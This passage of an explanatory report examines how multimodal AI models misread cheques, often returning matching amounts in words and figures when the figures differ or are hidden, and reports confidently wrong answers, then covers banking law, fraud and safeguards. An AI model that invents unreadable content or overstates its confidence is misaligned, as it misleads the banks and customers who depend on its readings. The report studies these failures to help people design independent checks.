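| Main collection (US, Singapore, India) | 124 | 12 (9.7%) | 5 (4.0%) |
| First Indian collection | 200 | 12 (6.0%) | 8 (4.0%) |
| Second Indian collection | 398 | 20 (5.0%) | 19 (4.8%) |
| Total | 722 | 44 (6.1%) | 32 (4.4%) |

These rates apply only to cheques whose two amounts differ. Such cheques are presumably rare, but they are the ones the comparison is meant to catch. If one cheque in 1,000 had this problem and the model hid 6% of the mismatches, it would hide six mismatches in every 100,000 cheques.

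The rate rose sharply when the figures were hidden. The researchers asked for the figures on images where a black box covered them but left the words visible. The correct response was to report no amount, but GPT-4.1 returned two equal amounts on 71.0% of the 124 cheques and Claude on 52.4%. A bank's software is unlikely to process a cheque with a black box on it, but a shadow, a fold or a thumb over the figures could have a similar effect.

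Most of the detailed tests used a larger group of 243 cheques, made up of the 124 plus 119 whose labels gave only one amount. The researchers counted the missing amount as zero, though it may still have been written on the cheque. If a cheque has 140 in both places but the person who labelled it left out the amount in figures, a model that correctly returns 140 twice is marked as making a false match. The 124 cheques with two labelled amounts are therefore the safer basis for conclusions.

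Even those labels may contain mistakes, because choosing cheques whose labels disagree also selects mislabelled ones. In a later BNY test, Gemini 3.5 Flash gave both amounts exactly as labelled on 96.0% of what appear to be the same 124 cheques, so probably no more than five have a wrong label. At least seven of GPT-4.1's twelve false matches therefore look real, but labelling mistakes could in principle explain all five of Claude's.

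The Indian cheques may also be less realistic than they sound. *Beyond Accuracy* (Patel, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a sample apparently related to the second collection as coming from a different "rendering pipeline", which suggests that software generated the images.

### An example with 17 and "twenty"

Choi and colleagues illustrate the problem with a cheque that has 17 in figures and "twenty" in words:

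| System | Figures, as read | Words, as read | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate readers | 17 | 20 | reject, and send to a person |
| One model, with a false match | 20 | 20 | accept |

Twenty may well be the right amount to pay, since banks normally follow the words when the two amounts conflict. The more serious problem is that nobody asks why the amounts differ, when the payer may have made a slip or somebody may have altered the cheque. If a customer pays the cheque in by phone and types 20, the false reading looks even safer because all three amounts now appear to agree.

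If a model's reading of the words influences its reading of the figures, its own mistakes could also go unnoticed on ordinary cheques. Suppose both amounts on a cheque are 140, but the model misreads the words as "seven hundred forty". A separate figures reader would probably return 140, and the bank would reject the cheque because the two readings differ. If the words sway the model's reading of the figures, it returns 740 twice and the bank accepts the wrong amount.

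Suppose that the model misreads the words on 2% of cheques, and that on 6% of those it returns the same wrong amount for the figures. The two readings would then be wrong but match on 12 in 10,000 cheques, compared with about 2 in the earlier example of two separate readers that struggle with the same handwriting. If the figures were always hidden and the 6% became 71%, there would be 142. The 6% and 71% come from cheques whose words and figures gave different amounts, and the BNY study didn't measure how often a false match hides a mistake on an ordinary cheque.

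### What changed the rate

The researchers presented the same 243 cheques in ten ways. The table gives the rate of false matches for nine of them. These rates include the cheques with a missing label, so comparisons between rows are more informative than the rates themselves.

| What the model saw | GPT-4.1 | Claude 4.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Full image for both amounts | 5.3% | 5.8% |
| A separate crop for each amount | 2.9% | 5.3% |
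| Crop for the figures, full image for the words | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| Full image for the figures, crop for the words | 16.0% | 15.2% |
| Coloured boxes around both amounts | 14.4% | 9.9% |
| Separate requests, each with one box | 14.8% | 4.9% |
| Numbered gridlines over the cheque | 39.1% | 24.3% |
| Words covered, figures visible | 6.2% | 5.8% |
| Figures covered, words visible | 73.7% | 49.0% |

The model did best when it read the figures from a cropped image and the words from the full image. Cropping the words instead, and reading the figures from the full image, roughly tripled the rate compared with using the full image for both. This fits the idea that visible words influence how the model reads the figures. Covering the words had almost no effect, so the influence seems to run mainly in one direction.

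Coloured boxes and gridlines, meant to direct the model to the right part of the cheque, generally increased false matches. The researchers suggest that marking both amounts may prompt the model to treat them as a pair. The gridlines may also have covered some of the handwriting, which would already have been hard to read because the images were only 512 pixels wide. For a six-inch cheque, that is about 85 dots per inch, less than half the resolution that banks commonly use.

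The researchers also gave the models a picture of a table with ten worked examples, half of them with matching amounts. On the 124 cheques, this cut Claude's rate of false matches from 6.5% to 0.8%, but GPT-4.1's rose from 5.6% to 8.9%. The share of cheques on which GPT-4.1 read both amounts correctly also rose, by 23.4 percentage points. A bank that chose its instructions only by how accurately the model read the amounts could therefore end up with more false matches.

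The starting rates here differ from the earlier 9.7% and 4.0% because the researchers used a more detailed instruction. With it, Claude produced slightly more false matches than GPT-4.1, whereas earlier it had produced fewer than half as many. The numbers are too small to rank the two models, and a bank would have to test its own instructions.

### Did the models copy one amount to the other?

Choi and colleagues warn that equal answers don't prove copying. A model could misread the figures and happen to arrive at the amount written in words, or give the same default answer for both. Patel and colleagues found a default answer in a small model they had trained on cheques that were all dated 2024. It returned the date 06/05/2024 for each of 400 cheques in a different style.

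The test with separate crops also produced some matches that are hard to explain as copying, since each request was supposed to show only one amount. However, according to the published coordinates, the words crop covers half the width of the figures crop, so the request for the words may have included some of the digits.

Still, copying is the most plausible explanation for much of the effect, because a default answer or an unlucky misreading doesn't easily explain why the rate rises to 71% when the figures are missing but the words remain. The result also depended heavily on how the researchers presented the cheque. About 70% of the 243 cheques produced a false match in one to three of the ten tests, and none did so in eight or more.

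Other research shows that multimodal models can replace the text on a page with more likely text. In *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026) scrambled letters within printed words and had 15 systems extract the text, with no instructions about how to treat the altered words. Tesseract and another traditional reader never restored the original word. Qwen3.5-4B, a general-purpose model, restored 27% of the scrambled words, and a model designed for reading documents restored 59%. The letters were clear, so poor image quality can't explain these changes. Gemini 3 Flash restored none of the words, so not every multimodal model does this.

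Training may also make models less likely to fill in missing text. In *Seeing is Believing?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested models on identity cards, invoices and prescriptions with blurred or covered writing. They trained a fairly small model to distinguish what it could read from what it could not, and it scored about 28 percentage points higher than GPT-4o at answering without inventing text.

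### High confidence in false matches

A confidence threshold may not catch a false match. In a separate run, Choi and colleagues prompted GPT-4.1 to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. It returned equal amounts on 55 of the 243 cheques, and its average confidence on those was 94.9 for the figures and 94.3 for the words, compared with 83.7 and 74.5 over all the cheques. Claude's average confidence rating for the figures was lower on its false matches (65.2) than over all the cheques (75.9).

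Accepting only answers with a confidence of at least 90 made GPT-4.1's results worse. The model read 67.9% of the figures correctly overall, but only 63.5% of those that passed the threshold. About 33 of the 35 rejected readings were correct.

The treatment of missing labels probably exaggerates this failure. If a model finds no figures, returns zero and gives no confidence, the researchers count the confidence as zero. The threshold then rejects the answer, even though it counts as correct if the label is missing. Some of the confident "false" matches could also be correct readings of figures that nobody labelled. The published confidence results don't separate the 124 safer cheques from the rest, so they are weaker evidence than the false-match rates.

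Tests on other documents also suggest that a model's own confidence is a poor guide to whether it has read correctly. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Perception, Layout, and Validation*, tested two models on invoices and advertising order forms for the Singaporean bank OCBC. A correct reading received a higher confidence than a wrong one between 55% and 74% of the time, depending on the model and the documents, where guessing would give 50%. Asking the same model five times and checking whether its answers agreed was no better overall, because the model often repeated the same mistake.

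### Newer models

In a later test, BNY told GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash not to copy one amount to the other. Choi and colleagues didn't report false matches in that study, but its accuracy figures limit how many there could have been. Every false match on these cheques includes at least one wrong amount, so Gemini could have produced false matches on at most 4.0% of them. The same reasoning gives limits of 16.1% for Claude and 50.8% for GPT-5.1, which are too high to show whether either model improved on its predecessor.

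All three models read amounts more accurately in words than in figures. Gemini made errors only in the figures. Claude correctly read 97.6% of the amounts in words and 85.5% of those in figures, and GPT-5.1 read 83.1% and 63.7% respectively. If words are easier for these models to read, the models may also use them to work out figures that are unclear.

Developers have since released newer models, which may well read cheques better, though there seems to be no published false-match rate for them. Better reading should reduce false matches on clear images, but it can't recover a figure hidden by a shadow, so banks still need to know whether a model will leave that amount blank.

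### Are banks already using such models?

State Bank of India, the country's largest lender, uses AI that includes large language models to process cheques of up to 10,000 rupees, a little over $100, according to Business Standard's *SBI uses AI to underwrite nearly ₹1 trillion in MSME loans*. These make up about a quarter of its cheques and go through with practically no human intervention. Mint's *SBI uses AI to underwrite nearly ₹1 trillion of MSME loans* (2026) adds that a risk unit regularly checks a sample for errors. The bank's chairman said in August 2026 that "our total cheque processing is moving to AI", according to EdexLive's *Banking jobs pivot*.

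None of these reports states whether one model reads both amounts, so they don't show that the bank has this weakness. The 10,000-rupee limit reduces the possible loss on each cheque. If the bank extends the system to larger cheques, a false match could become much more expensive.

J.P. Morgan uses large language models for "complex review tasks" in its lockbox service, which receives and processes cheques that people post to companies. The bank reports accuracy above 99.999% for the service as a whole. According to Tearsheet's *How J.P. Morgan Payments eliminated 13 billion keystrokes a year*, other computer vision and machine learning software extracts the payment information, while the language models help with exceptions. That arrangement could keep the original readings independent. But unclear amounts tend to become exceptions, so it would matter whether a language model ever settles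 a disagreement between the figures and the words.

### Keeping the two readings independent

The most direct solution is to crop the figures and the words separately and send each crop in its own request, so that the model cannot use the words when it reads the figures. The crops must not overlap, and the model must be able to answer "unreadable". The bank's software should treat that answer as a reject and not fill in the amount from the words.

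Cheques have different layouts, so the software also has to find each amount before cropping it. *Check Field Detection Agent (CFD-Agent)* (Halder, Tong and Wu, 2025) describes a prototype built at U.S. Bank that does this without special training. One model proposes boxes that might contain writing. GPT-4 reads the whole cheque and the text in each box, and the software looks for the box that best matches each amount. GPT-4 might already have replaced the 17 with a 20 when it read the whole cheque, which could bring back the original problem. Finding the figures by their position or the printed currency sign would avoid that.

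A second reader offers more protection if it works differently from the first. A traditional reader that sees only the figures can't take the amount from the words. Another multimodal model offers less certain protection, because the two models can make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often give the same answer when both are wrong, and that more accurate models do so more often. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), four models from OpenAI and Anthropic all got the same six of 46 difficult questions wrong. Neither study tested handwriting, but both are reasons not to treat agreement between two such models as proof that they read the amount correctly.

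Jin and colleagues' results also support using a mixture of checks. They combined the model's answer with a traditional text reader's output, each item's usual position on the page, image quality, and rules such as whether the amounts on an invoice add up. As a result, their measure of how well confidence separates right from wrong readings rose to at least 90%. Adding a second multimodal model improved it only slightly. The full system could approve 49% to 72% of items automatically while keeping errors among them to 10% or less. A bank would need a far lower error rate for cheques, so it would have to send more of them to people.

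The traditional reader's confidence score may also be useful. Choi and colleagues applied a threshold of 0.90 to scores from Microsoft's Azure text reader in GPT-4.1's run. Of the figures, 58.0% passed, and 98.6% of those were right, compared with 92.2% before the threshold. They didn't test whether these scores catch false matches in particular.

A bank should also send some cheques for review even when the amounts agree, such as those with faint or partly covered figures or an unusually large sum. Random checks help, but they could take a long time to reveal a problem that affects only six cheques in 100,000. Test cheques with two different amounts would reveal it much sooner. If the system flagged all the cheques in a test of 300, the bank could be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of similar cheques. Some of the test images should have a shadow over the figures, since a model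 that flags mismatches on clear cheques may still fill in an amount it cannot read.

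## Who loses money when a cheque is misread, and does fraud work this way today?

When an American bank misreads a cheque and pays too much, the person who wrote the cheque loses the money first, but the bank that accepted the deposit usually bears the loss in the end. Cheque fraud is common in the United States, but it mostly involves stolen, altered or counterfeit cheques. Deliberately causing a misread would probably earn a criminal less, and it would leave an image of the cheque showing the correct amount in the bank's files.

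### Following the $300

Suppose somebody writes a cheque for $401 and the depositing bank's software reads it as $701, as commercial software did with one altered image in the 2020 experiment. The depositing bank adds $701 to the depositor's account and sends the image and the number to the paying bank, which takes $701 from the writer's account. If everything then goes well, the $300 error passes from one party to the next until nobody is out of pocket:

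| Step | Writer | Depositor | Depositing bank | Paying bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying bank pays $701 | −$300 | +$300 | 0 | 0 |
| Paying bank refunds the writer | 0 | +$300 | 0 | −$300 |
| Depositing bank repays the paying bank | 0 | +$300 | −$300 | 0 |
| Depositing bank takes the excess back from the depositor | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Refunds don't start until somebody notices the error. Both banks recorded the same number, so their accounts balance. The depositor may notice the mistake but gains from it. Only the cheque's writer has a reason to complain, and if they never check their account, they lose the $300 for good. If the depositor has emptied the account and disappeared, the process stops at the third row and the depositing bank bears the loss.

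The writer can suffer a second loss in the meantime. An account that is $300 short may not cover the next cheque, and if the paying bank wrongly refuses that cheque, the bank may have to pay for the harm this causes.

### The rules behind each refund

Most of the relevant law is in the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), a model law that American states have adopted with small changes. Under section 4-401, a bank may charge a customer's account only for payments the customer authorised. The cheque's writer authorised only $401, so the paying bank owes them the other $300.

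If the amounts in words and numbers on a cheque differ, "words prevail over numbers", according to the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 3-114*. BankersOnline's *POA* explains that this is still the rule even though machines now read cheques. Courts can apply it strictly. Adams Drafting's *The Texas Court of Appeals on Words-and-Digits Inconsistency* describes a loan dispute in which the court held that the debt was the $1,007,000 written in words, and refused to consider outside evidence.

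Britain has the same rule in section 9(2) of the Bills of Exchange Act 1882, and India has it in section 18 of the Negotiable Instruments Act 1881. A bank in either country may instead return the cheque unpaid and leave the writer to issue a new one. The rule doesn't apply to the $401 cheque, because its words and figures agree and only the bank's record is wrong.

The paying bank can recover its $300 under the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 4-209*. Anyone who encodes information about a cheque, or adds it in a form machines can use, guarantees to the banks that handle the cheque afterwards that the information is correct. The paying bank only has to show that the wrong amount caused its loss, not that the other bank was careless. If a customer of the depositing bank encoded the amount, as a company that scans its own cheques might, the depositing bank gives the guarantee too.

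Regulation CC, the federal rules on cheque handling, goes further by making every bank that passes the cheque on guarantee the encoded amount, not just the bank that encoded it (official commentary in BankersOnline's *Sec. 229.34*). The paying bank can therefore claim from whichever bank sent it the cheque, and that bank can claim from the one before.

A separate guarantee covers cheques that banks exchange as images. Under US federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, a bank that sends an image guarantees that the image accurately represents the paper cheque and that the amount sent with it is right. This guarantee extends to the writer of the cheque as well as to other banks, so the writer could in principle claim directly from the depositing bank, though going to their own bank is likely to be much easier.

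Regulation CC limits damages for breaking these guarantees to what the sending bank received for the cheque, plus interest and expenses. A claimant that doesn't give notice within 30 days of having reason to know about the problem can't recover any loss caused by its delay. A claimant has one year to sue.

Consumers have an additional right if their bank charged their account for a substitute check, the paper copy that Check 21 created. They have 40 days from receiving the statement or the copy to complain. If the bank hasn't settled the claim within ten business days, it must refund up to $2,500 while it investigates, which would cover the $300. But this right applies only if the bank provided a substitute check and settling the claim requires the original or a good copy. Banks now exchange nearly all cheques as images, so few people who lose money to a misread are likely to qualify.

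### Two expensive encoding errors

The best-documented disputes involve cheques that were read as smaller amounts than written. The danger is that the cheque writer's account will be empty by the time somebody corrects the error.

In December 2009 an Alabama company wrote a cheque for $100,000, and Citizens Bank, which took the deposit, encoded it as $1,000. The company had $199,083.39 in its account at Troy Bank, enough to pay the full amount. Citizens noticed the mistake 37 days after the deposit and used a Federal Reserve correction procedure to collect the missing $99,000 from Troy. By then the company's account was nearly empty, and Troy claimed a loss of $98,436.43, according to FindLaw's *Troy Bank and Trust Company v. The Citizens Bank*.

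A lower court blamed Troy for paying the correction without objecting, but the Alabama Supreme Court reversed that decision in 2014. Troy had become liable for the full $100,000 when it paid the $1,000 and didn't return the cheque in time, so objecting later would not have removed its debt. Citizens had to pay for the loss because the account could have covered the cheque if Citizens had encoded it correctly.

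The second dispute began in April 2000, when Commercial National Bank of Texarkana encoded a $240,000 cheque as $24,000. Its customer, a wholesaler named Douglas Companies, received $216,000 too little but didn't notice until November, because one financial controller had left and the next fell ill. Burnett's *Encoding Error Proves Costly* reports that the Federal Reserve rejected the correction as more than six months old, and that the bank then wrote to the paying bank, Wells Fargo, at the wrong address. The request reached the right office on 14 November, when the cheque writer's account still held enough money, but a creditor emptied the account the next day.

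Commercial National lost to both Douglas and Wells Fargo and had to pay their legal fees. The federal appeals court upheld the result in an opinion by Bye (2005). Wells Fargo had claimed, among other things, that Commercial National broke the encoding guarantee. Nine years later, the Alabama court said it could find no case applying that guarantee, so it may have overlooked this one.

Neither account establishes whether a person or a machine made the original error. But both errors moved the decimal point, by one place in Texarkana and two in Alabama, and a machine can make this kind of error if it misses a zero. Both cases also show that a correction can fail because of a slow office or a wrong address, even when nobody disputes the amount on the cheque.

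### How long does a customer have to complain?

Commercial National also argued that its account agreement required Douglas to report the error within 60 days. The courts rejected this because the clause covered only the customer's duties under UCC section 4-406, which concerns payments out of an account, but Douglas had received too little on a deposit.

Section 4-406 requires customers to check their statements reasonably promptly for forged signatures and altered cheques. Under the text in Justia's *2018 New Mexico Statutes* (2018), a customer who reports one too late can lose the right to a refund. The reporting limit is one year, but an account agreement can shorten it to as little as 30 days, according to LexisNexis (2018).

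It is less clear how this applies to the writer of the $401 cheque. The signature is genuine and nobody has changed the cheque, so the bank's mistake doesn't seem to be either of the problems section 4-406 requires customers to look for. But unlike Douglas, the writer lost money on a payment out of their account, and the bank's agreement may have a broader clause covering any error. A writer who notices the wrong amount should report it immediately rather than rely on the distinction.

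### What if somebody caused the misread?

If a depositor alters the image so that the software reads $701, the paying bank and the cheque's writer can make the same claims as they could if the misreading were accidental. The depositing bank may also have broken its guarantee that the image accurately represents the paper, although a court would have to decide whether changing a few pixels is enough to break it. No court seems to have ruled on this question.

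The depositing bank can pursue the depositor, who has committed fraud, but may not recover the money. It might also try to recover the loss from the software supplier, depending on their contract. These rules put the loss on the bank that chose the reading software and set its threshold, so that bank has good reason to invest in better checks. The paying bank could catch the error by reading the image again, but it has less reason to spend money on that if it can pass the loss back.

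### The cheque fraud that banks see

Criminals steal cheques from mailboxes and postal collection boxes, then alter them or make counterfeits, according to FINRA's *Tips to Avoid Mail Theft-Related Check Fraud* (2025). To alter a cheque chemically, they remove some of the original ink and replace the payee or the amount. A counterfeit is a new cheque that uses a real account's details. In a third type of fraud, somebody pays in the same genuine cheque twice.

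| Fraud | What is false | Can a person see it in the image? | Bank that usually bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate misread | the amount in the bank's records | yes, by comparing the image with the record | depositing bank |
| Altered cheque | the payee or amount on the paper | sometimes | depositing bank |
| Counterfeit | the whole cheque | sometimes | paying bank |
| Same cheque deposited twice | the second request for payment | no, both images can be genuine | depends on how each bank took the deposit |

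Under the Illinois General Assembly's *810 ILCS 5/4-401*, a bank that pays an altered cheque may charge its customer only for the original amount. It can usually recover the rest from the depositing bank. With a counterfeit, the paying bank normally bears the loss because it is supposed to know its own customer's signature. Banks may not be able to tell from an image whether a cheque was altered or counterfeited, so Regulation CC presumes that it was altered unless a bank can prove otherwise or the banks can all examine the original.

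Regulation CC also covers cheques that someone deposits by phone and then again on paper. If the second bank can't recover its money from the customer, it can claim from the first bank, which let the customer keep the paper cheque. The second bank loses that right if the cheque is endorsed for mobile deposit only at the first bank. It also has no claim under this rule if it too accepted only a photograph.

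FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime office, publishes the broadest figures. Financial institutions sent it over 350,000 reports of possible cheque fraud in 2021, or about one for every 31,000 cheques that Americans wrote. The total passed 680,000 in 2022, according to ABA Banking Journal (2023). The FBI and the Postal Inspection Service said in *Mail Theft-Related Check Fraud is on the Rise* (2025) that reports had nearly doubled between 2021 and 2023, so the 2023 total was probably close to the 2022 total. These are counts of suspicions, and one report can cover several cheques, so they don't measure how much money criminals took.

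In six months of 2023, FinCEN received 15,417 reports of cheque fraud linked to stolen mail from 841 institutions, involving $688 million in total, according to Independent Banker (2024). Postal Times' *USPS mail theft led to $688M in ‘suspicious activity’* (2024) notes that this total includes failed attempts, so actual losses were lower. The median report involved $14,215 and the average $44,774, according to FinCEN figures quoted by Bottomline.

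In January 2026, 58% of organisations surveyed said criminals had targeted cheques in the previous year, compared with 30% for direct withdrawals from bank accounts and 25% for wire transfers (Association for Financial Professionals' *Over 75% of US Firms Experienced Payments Fraud in 2025* (2026)). But forged and counterfeit items made up only 6.1% of the money lost to fraud in a July survey of 90 bank, credit union and financial technology executives, down 66% in a year, according to PYMNTS Intelligence's *Scams Get Personal* (2026). Scams, in which criminals trick customers into paying or giving up information, made up 22.4%. The two surveys can both be right because the first counts organisations that faced at least one attempt, while the second counts dollars lost across all kinds of fraud.

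Large thefts still happen. In September, Pape (2026, *Check fraud ring stole $7M from nine banks, credit unions*) reported on a federal indictment that describes a cheque fraud ring that stole $7 million from nine banks and credit unions. None of these figures separates out losses from misread amounts.

### Why choose an altered image?

In the cheque experiment, the two most profitable published examples would each have gained a depositor $300. It would take 48 such successes to exceed the $14,215 in the median stolen-mail report. The researchers succeeded on about one cheque in six, so this would require around 280 cheques. The depositor would also need a copy of the bank's software and, for each success, thousands of readings. The comparison is rough, because the FinCEN figure includes failed attempts and a report may cover more than one cheque. A larger cheque would also bring a larger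 gain, since turning the 4 into a 7 adds $3,000 to a cheque for $4,010.

Criminals also choose targets by how likely they are to succeed and remain anonymous, an American Bankers Association official says in *Neck and neck* (Hintze, 2026). Somebody who alters the image of a cheque made out to them has to pay it into an account the bank can trace to them, and the person who wrote the cheque knows who they are. FinCEN's data also show that criminals prefer simple methods that avoid bank tellers, according to American Banker's *FinCEN analyzed 15,000 check fraud cases. Here's what they found*. Altering an image avoids the teller but is far from simple.

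A deliberate misread is also easier to detect from the cheque's image than a skilful change to the amount on paper, because the image still shows the correct amount. If somebody has skilfully altered the paper, a bank employee who opens the image sees the false amount and may find nothing wrong.

A deliberate misread does have some advantages for a fraudster. The cheque and its signature are genuine, so checks for forgery should find nothing, and the depositor can blame the bank's software. An extra $300 might also go unnoticed for longer than the theft of a whole cheque, because the intended recipient has been paid and won't ask where the money is.

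Criminals would have more reason to try to cause a misreading if an attack worked on the first attempt, without access to the bank's software or its scores. They would also have more reason if banks stopped having people review large deposits, or relied on one AI model that might make the two amounts agree by itself. Better detection of counterfeits and altered paper could also push criminals towards other methods. However, The Clearing House and Bank Policy Institute's *Joint response to Federal Reserve RFI* (2026) notes that watermarks and holograms become less useful as more people deposit cheques as images. Criminals can exploit that weakness with counterfeits, without having to fool the software that reads the amount.

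### What can still catch the wrong amount?

Once the software has accepted $701, the bank still has several safeguards, but most of them look for something other than a wrong amount.

| Safeguard | What it does | Does it catch $401 recorded as $701? |
|---|---|---|
| Positive pay | compares each cheque with the issuer's own list | yes, if the issuer uses it |
| Deposit limit | blocks or reviews deposits above a set amount | only if $701 is over the limit |
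| Hold on funds | delays withdrawal | no, but it keeps the money available |
| Duplicate detection | looks for a cheque that somebody has already deposited | no |
| Writer's statement | lets the writer check what the bank charged | yes, if the writer looks |

Positive pay is the best of these. A company sends its bank the number and amount of each cheque it has written. If cheque 1052 arrives for $701 but is listed at $401, the bank asks the company what to do before the payment becomes final. This works for accidental and deliberate misreads, and for amounts altered on paper. It doesn't detect a changed payee unless the list includes names. The amounts have to come from the company's own records, because a list made by scanning the cheques could contain the same misread.

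Few consumers send their bank a list of the cheques they write, so positive pay mostly protects businesses. Since 2021, though, the Reserve Bank of India has required banks to offer it to anyone who writes a cheque for 50,000 rupees or more, and has allowed them to make it compulsory for cheques of 500,000 rupees or more.

A deposit limit mainly caps the size of a loss. If a customer can deposit up to $5,000 a day by phone, the limit stops a $4,010 cheque read as $7,010 but not a $401 cheque read as $701. It would also stop many errors that add a digit, such as a $900 cheque read as $9,000.

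A hold helps only if somebody looks for a problem before it ends. The FBI and USPIS warn that federal deadlines for releasing money are often too short for a bank or customer to discover fraud. If the bank releases the money after two days and the cheque's writer reads a statement once a month, the depositor could have the $300 for weeks before anyone complains. It would help much more if the writer got a phone alert showing the amount as soon as the bank charged it.

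Duplicate detection looks for cheques that arrive more than once, so it would not help with the $401 cheque, which has arrived only once. The Federal Reserve offers a service for this called Duplicate Check Notification, which The Clearing House and Bank Policy Institute want it to keep for as long as people use cheques. A misread could also hide a real duplicate. If a bank's software requires the amounts to match and reads the same cheque as $701 the first time and $401 the second, it may treat it as two cheques. Matching only the account and cheque numbers would avoid this.

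Most consumers must therefore rely on their statement to catch a misread cheque. The law lets a bank list just the cheque's number, amount and date, without a picture, so the writer needs their own record of the amount. With a note on the cheque stub, they can find the error in seconds. Otherwise, they may not remember whether cheque 1052 was for $401 or $701, though they can ask the bank for a copy, which it must be able to provide for seven years.
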